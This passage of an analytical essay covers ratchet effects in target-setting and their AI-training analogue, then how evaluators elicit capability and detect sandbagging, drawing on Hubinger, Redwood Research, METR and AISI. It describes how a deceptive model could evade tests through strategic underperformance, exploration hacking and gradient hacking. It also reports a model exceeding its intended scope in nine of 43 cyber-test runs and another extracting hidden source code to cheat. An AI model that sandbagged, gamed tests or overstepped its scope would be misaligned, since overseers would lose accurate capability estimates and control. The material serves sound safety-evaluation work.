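In a group, each person could work at full speed and hope that others would hold back, but a three-minute conversation restored some of the restraint. Cardella and Depew also found that holding back made people less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less. Holding back can therefore bring people's actual ability closer to the low target set from their restrained work.

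Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. Cardella and Depew cite a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer in which tree planters worked more slowly during a trial period when low output could earn them a higher rate later. But *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses nine annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, found that good results led to higher targets that managers saw as easier to reach. It therefore rejects the ratchet effect as an explanation of how these targets worked. The finding was stronger where employers could make credible long-term commitments. Raising a target may do no harm if the increase is smaller than the gain in ability that a good result reveals.

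### Whether AI training has the same problem

Moving targets are common in AI training. The average reward that GRPO subtracts rises as the model improves, and some training methods also adjust the tasks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a system that discards problems the current model solves in all eight attempts or in none. *DUEL* (2026) proves that, under idealized conditions, the problems in its training method get harder as the model gets better at them.

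An update that rewards each output separately doesn't teach a model to hold back when good answers raise its target. Suppose a good answer today raises the capability estimate by 0.1. The program then subtracts an extra 0.1 from the reward for every answer tomorrow, which cancels out on average by the baseline proof, and the reward for today's answer doesn't change. The factory worker holds back only because the worker adds up the rewards from both days.

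Some training set-ups also add up scores, with the reward being the total over several tasks in an episode. If the target rises within the episode, holding back on an early task can earn a higher total, as in the example, where the total is 2.4 instead of 2.0. Training would then reinforce holding back. Keeping the target fixed throughout each episode removes this incentive.

The way a developer chooses among models can have the same effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested simple learners that could make a bad prediction now to make later predictions easier. Under ordinary step-by-step training, the learners didn't do this. The researchers then trained several learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. Because this selection depended partly on later results,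 it often produced learners that did sacrifice current predictions. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment prevented this in the simple tests, but didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

These learners were far simpler than language models, but the same problem could arise when a developer runs several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best capability-relative score. A version that had kept its own targets low would look better than it was. Comparing versions by absolute score avoids this.

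A model that reasons about its training might also hold back without any such selection. Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they know enough about the training, although they were less inclined to act on such plans. This is evidence about resisting training in general, and nobody seems to have shown a language model underperforming specifically to keep a capability estimate low. For now, we can only infer that risk from the incentives.

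The precautions take fairly little effort. A developer can set the capability estimates before training, using demonstrations or separate elicitation, and keep them fixed for the whole run. The estimates will become outdated as the model improves, but on fresh samples this affects only the noise in training. Basing the estimate on the average of many copies of the model is less promising. People in Cardella and Depew's groups worked at full speed because each could leave the restraint to others, whereas copies of one model might all make the same choice without communicating.

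## Deciding whether to trust an output or a system

After training, people have to decide whether to use a particular output, whether to conclude that a system can't do something, and whether to give a system wider responsibility.

### Using a single output

Suppose a firm uses a system to answer clients' tax questions. A right answer earns the firm 100 and a wrong one costs it 2,000. If the system is right 90% of the time, the expected value of using an answer is

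0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110

The firm would do better to discard the answer even if 90% is the best this system can do, because the errors would cost just as much with no shortfall. By contrast, an answer from a system that is right 99% of the time is worth +79, even if that system could have reached 99.9%.

With a gain of G and a loss of L, an answer is worth using when the chance p that it is right satisfies

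p > L / (G + L)

Here the threshold is 2,000/2,100, or about 95.2%. Average accuracy can hide large differences between kinds of questions. Suppose 70% of the questions are routine, and the system gets 99% of those right but only 69% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which is below the threshold. If the firm can tell the two kinds apart and uses only the routine answers, it gains 79 on each of them, or an average of about 55 across all questions.

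Checking can also make an unreliable system worth using. If a reviewer costs 10 per answer, catches 80% of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one, the expected value rises from −110 to +40. With these numbers, the reviewer has to catch more than 60% of the errors for the expected value to be positive.

For a single output, a shortfall is mainly useful for deciding what to try next. If a better prompt would raise accuracy to 98%, the firm could gain 58 per answer. Withheld effort is more serious, because L has to be the average cost of the errors the system actually makes. If a system deliberately made errors only where a mistake costs 10,000, its accuracy would still be 90%, but the firm would lose an average of 910 per answer.

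### What successes and failures show

A system that succeeds at a task has shown that it can do it, even if it was performing below its best, but a failure shows inability only if someone had elicited the system's best performance.

Let a be the tester's initial estimate of the chance that the system has the ability, e the chance that the test brought out its best, and s the chance that an able system at its best passes. Assume that a system without the ability, or one that is not at its best, always fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system has the ability after it fails once is

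a(1 − es) / (1 − aes)

The table uses a = 50% and s = 90%.

| Chance that the test brought out the system's best | Chance it has the ability after one failure | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 35% | 33% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The last column assumes that the system did its best on all ten attempts or on none. Repeating a test rules out bad luck but does very little to show whether the system did its best.

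The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported results of both kinds on 1 December 2026. Its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike an earlier range, it has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures for three OpenAI models:

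| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Readers can interpret the two Astra models' results without knowing how hard the models were trying. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 runs, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below 78%. The remaining doubts are about the test conditions. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. The results therefore don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, or that a member of the public could get them to try.

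GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. They may well show that it lacked the ability, but the same model had looked incapable before because it was tested with the wrong settings. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game once the test software let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its record of past work. A tester who relied on the leaderboard would have badly underestimated the model, although nothing suggests that it was holding back on purpose.

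Evidence that AI systems fail at a task also goes out of date. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models had solved a much harder cyber range, which AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected to remain unsolved for much longer.

### Four kinds of evaluation

To rule out an ability, a tester needs some reason to think the system was performing at its best. *When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) sorts evaluations by the assumption each one needs. A capabilities evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, and an alignment evaluation tests when it would actually try.

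| Kind of evaluation | What the tester does | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural, no fine-tuning | Gives the model the task and scores the result | The model isn't gaming the evaluation |
| Behavioural, after reinforcement learning | Trains the model on the task with rewards, then scores it | No exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying outputs that training would reward |
| Behavioural, after fine-tuning on matching examples | Splits a set of examples at random, trains on one part and tests on the other | No gradient hacking, where a model interferes with how training changes it |
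| Understanding-based | Examines how the model works inside | Not yet known |

The first kind of test includes most ordinary benchmarks. These tests don't penalize wrong answers, so a model that knows it is being tested can give whatever answer suits it. Making the test realistic may not help, because a cautious model could assume that every situation is a test until it sees something testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor.

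Reinforcement learning makes deliberate failure harder to sustain, unless the model avoids exploring. Starting from weak human demonstrations helps only if the model can't tell which tasks people are able to demonstrate, and Hubinger describes a case where it can. Suppose testers train a deceptive model to look for signs of deception in its own workings. If nobody has caught it yet, the model can infer that people have no demonstrations of detecting its kind of deception. It can then safely fail to find any, and the testers may wrongly conclude that there is none.

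Fine-tuning on matching examples avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to explore. To defeat it, a model would have to influence its own training, for example by committing to fail badly if it notices that its goal has changed. Training would then tend to leave the goal unchanged, because changing it would worsen performance. Hubinger expects this to be very difficult and would trust such tests until models are well into the superhuman range, except for models that can edit their own parameters or keep a database of commitments.

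Both kinds of training mainly show what a model can do, because once a model has been trained to do something, its behavior no longer shows whether it would have chosen to do it. In 2023 Hubinger thought this was tolerable for the time being, because most models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried. Later, testers would need a reliable alignment evaluation, perhaps one based on understanding a model's internal workings, but nobody yet knew how to measure that understanding.

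### Objections to relying on fine-tuning

Redwood Research objects that fine-tuning could fail for more ordinary reasons than gradient hacking. A developer may be able to obtain only a few demonstrations, which might not be enough. If a model performs below its ability on one task in a thousand, training puts little pressure on it to improve there, even if that task is the dangerous one, because a single task hardly affects the average error.

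Long answers create a subtler problem. In fine-tuning, the model predicts each word of a demonstration that somebody else wrote, but in the test it continues its own text. Models can often recognize text that they didn't write, so a model could perform at full ability while imitating and underperform when continuing its own text. The training and test conditions then differ, even if the tester has split the tasks at random. As a remedy, Redwood Research describes mixing human and model passages irregularly within each demonstration so that the model can't predict who will write the next word. Developers can also watch for a growing gap between how well a model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

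Some abilities may not come from training on the task. A model that learned to pick up skills over several days of work might also be able to do so over a month, even though no developer had trained it on a month-long task. If training on a task can't produce an ability, it may not be able to bring out that ability either.

Redwood Research is more optimistic about exploration hacking. People can suggest a strategy and check that the model follows it competently. One model could propose the strategies and another could check the work, with a person stepping in when performance looks suspiciously poor. Adding noise to the model or training only part of it might make gradient hacking manageable too.

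What a test requires also depends on whose efforts it is meant to anticipate. If the concern is criminals misusing a model, the tester needs a team at least as skilled and well staffed as the criminals. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. But no team can stand in for the whole research community, so once a developer has released a model's parameters, an upper limit on what people could do with it may not last. If the concern is what the model might do by itself, the developer needs a skilled team and also has to rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

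Hubinger's ordering still seems a reasonable guide to which test to prefer, but moving from one kind of test to the next doesn't settle whether to trust a system. Trying the same elicitation on password-locked models is a useful check with two limits, according to Redwood Research. A model good enough to defeat elicitation might also hide that skill from the check, and nobody can build a check for an ability that no one has observed.

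### Giving a system wider responsibility

Giving a system more important work or less supervision means trusting outputs that nobody has seen yet. The case for doing so includes both good work so far and a reason to think it will continue.

| | Close to the system's best | Well below the system's best |
|---|---|---|
| **Good enough for the job** | Widen its responsibility in steps and keep checking the work | Use the outputs that pass, but hold its responsibility where it is until someone finds the cause |
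| **Not good enough** | Don't use it for this job. Choose another system or an easier task | Try more elicitation and score it again. Don't treat the failure as evidence of inability |

The top-right cell is the easiest to overlook because nothing in it looks broken. Suppose a software team needs programs that score at least 0.70. The short program from the earlier example scored 0.80, 0.15 below what the system could have reached. The team can use it, since the test suite has checked it and the cause of the shortfall doesn't change what the program does.

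Giving the system more responsibility is a different decision, because something kept it at 0.80 and the team doesn't know whether the same thing will affect the next job. If the cause was a vague prompt, the team can easily fix it. If the system held back on purpose, it has some control over the quality of its work and might lower it further when the stakes are higher or nobody is checking. The team may also have designed its precautions for a weaker system than the one it has.

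Some shortfalls result from the user's own choices. A team that runs a system on a low-compute setting should expect less than the system's best. When judging effort, the team should compare the system's performance with the best it can do on that setting. When judging how much damage the system could do, the team should use the highest estimate available.

To look for the cause of a shortfall, the team can give the system more time, a clearer prompt or one good demonstration, and compare its shortfalls on different kinds of work. Redwood Research argues that a system trying to hide poor effort faces a dilemma. If it holds back on only a few tasks, for example by putting unusually many bugs into important safety research, the pattern looks suspicious. If it holds back on all research, it has to keep doing so while many engineers work to make it better at research. The dilemma is weaker when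 nobody knows how well the system should do. For example, few people could say how good a model ought to be at altering its own internal activity to fool a detector.

A shortfall across all kinds of work is therefore more likely to come from the set-up, while one confined to sensitive work is more suspicious, though neither pattern proves the cause. If the team can't find the cause, it can reasonably keep the system in its present job, where tests catch bad outputs, and refuse to extend it to work that nobody can test.

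A system in the top left cell can still be unsafe, because neither score measures whether it stays within its instructions. In another AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. It would have earned full marks on both scores for retrieving the data, however it did so. An organization that gives a system more responsibility therefore also needs evidence about how the system behaves, which Hubinger found the hardest part to supply.

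### How developers deal with elicitation and withheld effort

The leading developers' safety frameworks set precautions according to what a model can do. OpenAI's has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and Constantin reports that OpenAI and AISI both think the two Astra models meet it. Anthropic's has thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. A model that underperformed on a test could therefore get weaker precautions than it should.

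The usual first step is to remove the model's refusals. When METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied what METR (2026) calls a "railfree" version, along with the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up its agent software. According to Redwood Research, training a model to comply with every request will probably remove a general aversion to harmful tasks, because some of those tasks will come up in the training. But the same training may not change a model that holds back only on the few most important tests.

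Developers and evaluators also look directly for signs that a model is withholding effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. This evidence depends partly on the developer's answers being true and on the model's reasoning reflecting what it is really doing.

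Cheating makes the estimates harder to interpret. METR detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. Counting them as successes would overstate what the model can do honestly, while counting them as failures could understate it, since the model might have been able to do the work without the shortcut.

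Sometimes a model does too well on a test for the results to show its limit. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic printed METR's summary in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

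Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument that misalignment poses little risk by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It separately argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from diffuse sandbagging, meaning underperformance spread across many tasks. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities or recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

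Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker to them than the public evidence suggested, because they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The review was fairly light, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't remove anything.

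METR had reached a similar verdict in May 2026 on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation suggested that the model wasn't capable of it.

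By November, that kind of reassurance was becoming less convincing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to be informative. A developer in that position needs harder tests to keep arguing that a model can't do something. Otherwise it has to rely on safeguards and evidence of alignment, which Jurkovic and colleagues had found the weaker part of Anthropic's case.
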